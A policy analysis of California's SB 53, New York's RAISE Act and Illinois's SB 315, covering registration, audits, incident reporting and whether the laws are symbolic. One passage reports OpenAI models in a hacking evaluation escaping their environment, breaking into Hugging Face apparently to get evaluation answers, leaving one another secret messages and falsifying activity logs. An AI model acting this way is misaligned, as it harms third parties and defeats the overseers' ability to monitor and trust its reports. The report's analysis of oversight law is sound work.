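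Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after lawmakers promised to amend it. They introduced the amendment in January, and she signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original article with a new one that uses much of California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also gave developers until January 2027 to prepare. The first version would have taken effect 90 days after signature.

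The new version dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million. It applies California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. But it also created a regulator. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and no longer to the attorney general. The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives that office four things that California's act lacks:

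- Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years.
- The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed.
- Those companies pay the cost of running the scheme, in proportional shares.
- The office can write rules, including rules that require further reports.

Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

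The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers have until January 1 to register. On November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to bring cases under the act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, will lead the unit and that hiring has begun. DIGIT made its first full-time appointment only in September, when Hochul chose Marc Gilman to run the RAISE work, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Staff from the wider department were already working on RAISE.

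### Illinois adds auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third law built on the same template. Its main addition is an audit requirement, which California and New York had removed from their bills. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure.

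The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. The developer also may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reviews the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. New York City's law on hiring software has no comparable rule on access to records.

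An auditor under SB 315 mainly checks whether the company has done what it promised, so a company that promises little in its framework can get a clean report even from a thorough auditor.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | SB 315, Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
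| Heavier duties apply to | All developers of covered models | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 |
| Outside audit | Yearly | Optional | Optional | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Shutdown ability | Required | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
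| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | Safety staff | None | Safety staff |
| Registration | No | No | At least every two years | Yearly |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Duties begin | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, some in 2028 |

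### SB 53 since January 2026

The largest developers had published safety frameworks before California required them, as the legislature noted in SB 53, so a framework on a company's website in 2026 is weak evidence that the law had any effect. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". By July, according to a Future of Life Institute index cited by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they came close to certain dangers. SB 53 allows this as long as a company that makes a material change to its framework publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

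The first prominent allegation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the act with the release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said the model had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI disputed this. Before 2026 the dispute would have been about a broken promise, but SB 53 makes it about a possible violation of the law. A judge would have to decide whether there was a violation by interpreting a document that OpenAI wrote.

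A much bigger test followed in the summer. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack, in a closed environment with their usual safety filters off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation. About 700 AI agents took part. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

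OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

One clause that might have applied covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the exemption as covering OpenAI's test. That is debatable, since OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, and its agents also left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs without being asked to. But the state would still have had to find that the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it made no such finding.

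New York and Illinois use the same definition, under which the attack was not reportable, so their 72-hour deadline would have made no difference. SB 1047's broader definition covered incidents that raised the risk of critical harm, even if they had not yet caused any. Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the attack. He wrote it and has an interest in saying so, but its text supports him. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the episode shows the need for better rules on sharing information.

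Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened an investigation into the attack. The number of other incidents developers have reported is not public, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must start producing anonymous summaries of them from January 1, 2027. None of the seven AI laws that opponents are known to have challenged in court is a frontier safety law. That fits the earlier pattern, in which companies sued over laws that burdened them.

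### The case that these laws are symbolic

In both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, legislators recorded that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that they were acting because not all developers reported enough. A company must describe how it "approaches" ten topics, such as setting danger thresholds and securing its models against theft. No state official can reject the description as too weak. A company is less likely to break a vague framework than a precise one, so the penalty for breaking one gives a cautious lawyer a reason to remove specific promises.

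This resembles the symbolic compliance that Lauren Edelman found among employers under civil rights law. On this view, the frontier laws will last because they cost companies little. The EU's rules for general-purpose models impose similar duties, so a company that sells in Europe and all three states would save almost nothing if one state repealed its law, and it has no reason to pay for a repeal campaign.

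The argument describes only the leading companies, but the laws also bind any large developer that would rather publish nothing. They also forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which a voluntary policy does not. A company that stopped publishing its risk assessments because of competition would now be breaking the law, though nobody can observe this deterrent while the company would publish anyway.

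### The case that they are a base for stronger laws

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the act as a first step. It argues that governments know too little about AI risks to write good detailed rules but will be too late if they wait. A transparency law makes companies disclose what they know, which legislators can then use to write the next law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a conservative think tank usually wary of regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

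Events since the summer partly support this. Illinois added audits to the shared template nine months after California adopted it. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which CalMatters described as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

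On November 18, Governor Newsom's administration announced recommendations for safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Together, these recommendations are stricter than SB 1047.

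But they are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Wiener spent the autumn running for Congress. California and New York both dropped mandatory audits under pressure from companies, which will lobby again when legislators draft a bill.

SB 53 also probably did not produce the evidence that changed minds. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, and OpenAI chose to disclose its part. Outside researchers studied the attack on OpenAI's terms, looking only at an 18-day period and agreeing not to examine how well the company had responded. The reporting system that was supposed to inform legislators contained no report of the attack.

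SB 53 did make it easier to hold someone to account. Legislators could summon an official responsible for incident reports, ask why he had not received one, and learn from his answer about a definition they could change. Without the act, that hearing would have been a general discussion of AI. The American steamboat law of 1838 is a reasonable comparison, since Congress learned from its failure which parts to fix, such as who paid the inspectors.

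By this report's definition, SB 53 was more symbolic than not in its first year, because there is little evidence that it changed what developers did. The second reading is a prediction about later laws and could still prove right.

### How the three laws score

The scores below are judgements on the six features that help regulatory laws last. The scores for New York and Illinois are based on the laws' text and on preparation, because most of the duties in those laws have not begun.

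| Feature | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficiaries who would notice repeal | Weak: a few safety staff and advocacy groups | Weak: no whistleblower rights, so even fewer | Medium: audit firms will have paid work from 2028 |
| Companies that have already paid to comply | Medium: frameworks exist and cost little to keep | Medium: same documents, plus yearly fees | Weak: audits are a new cost every year |
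| Agency with staff and money | Medium: existing offices, no dedicated funding | Strong: own office, paid for by developers | Medium: existing agency, with a filing fee |
| Legal form that courts accept | Medium: mostly factual, but a pending appeal could change the test | Medium: mostly factual, but no model may operate without a filing | Medium: companies must publish an auditor's criticism |
| Support from both parties | Weak: only Democrats sponsored it | Medium: Republicans also voted for the 2025 bill | Strong: Republicans promote it |
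| Power to update details | Weak: officials can only recommend changes | Medium: office can add reports, but thresholds are fixed | Weak: agency mainly recommends changes |

California's staffing score would be lower without Attorney General Bonta, who said in February that he was building an AI oversight programme, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Criterion AI. A less interested successor could let the programme lapse, since SB 53 does not fund it. Support from both parties is unusually visible in Illinois, where Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) presents the act to the party's own voters as an achievement.

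The low scores for updating matter because all three laws fix the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, while models below it keep improving. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed it by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers often do not publish how much computing they used. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that requiring legislation for each change would be a serious flaw in a federal law, but matters less in California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year.

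New York's published list also avoids the doubt about what a missing audit meant, which undermined New York City's law on hiring software. If a company that seems large enough is missing from DIGIT's list, a journalist or competitor can ask why. The fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, but it continues until the company files.

The greatest threat to these laws differs by state. California's act will most likely stay in force but miss the events people care about, as it did in July. Repeal is unlikely while Democrats control the state and companies can comply cheaply.

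The main threat to New York's act is that Congress could override it. A strong state office like DIGIT offers some protection against neglect and lobbying, but none against Congress. A federal ceiling on state rules, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would take away most of DIGIT's work, though the Democrats' midterm victory has made that less likely. New York has also already rewritten its own act once, but now that DIGIT exists, the governor has a reason to keep the act.

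Illinois's SB 315 faces the risk that defeated Colorado's AI Act, because its framework and audit duties begin almost eighteen months after signature. Until then, the audit firms that might defend those duties earn nothing from them. Companies that persuaded two states to drop audits have until 2028 to persuade Illinois to do the same. They can also ask Congress for an easier federal rule, but SB 315 lets a company follow a federal law instead of the state act only if that law requires equivalent outside audits. A federal law without such audits would release companies from the state act only if Congress preempted it.

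### Evidence that would tell the two readings apart

Any effect of the penalties will be easiest to see in the frameworks, because companies now publish a justification for every material change. If the frameworks become shorter and vaguer after the laws take effect, the penalties are probably discouraging companies from making promises. More detailed frameworks would be evidence against this, especially from companies that had published none before 2026.

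A company's decision to hold back a model is stronger evidence but harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August, after concluding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its framework, but so did the company's own policy, and OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach. Bonta's investigation, or any lawsuit over the attack, might obtain internal documents that could show whether OpenAI's lawyers raised the act.

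If California's first annual summary lists no incidents for a year in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, the definition of an incident is too narrow to be useful. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, but DIGIT could use its rulemaking power in 2027 to ask for reports of near misses. A decision not to would suggest that the office mainly processes forms.

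Penalizing a company for breaking its own safety framework would show that the commitments in it are binding, especially if the company had caused no visible harm. One case might be enough to change how other companies write and follow their frameworks.

The clearest test of whether SB 53 is symbolic may be how AI companies respond to a bill that would let California order a shutdown or reject a framework as inadequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a change of position that committed OpenAI to little in August, when the details were still open. A bill with those powers would constrain it much more. If OpenAI and its competitors support such a bill, or fail to block it, SB 53 will have led to a stronger law. If they defeat it and praise the existing act instead, the symbolic reading will look right.
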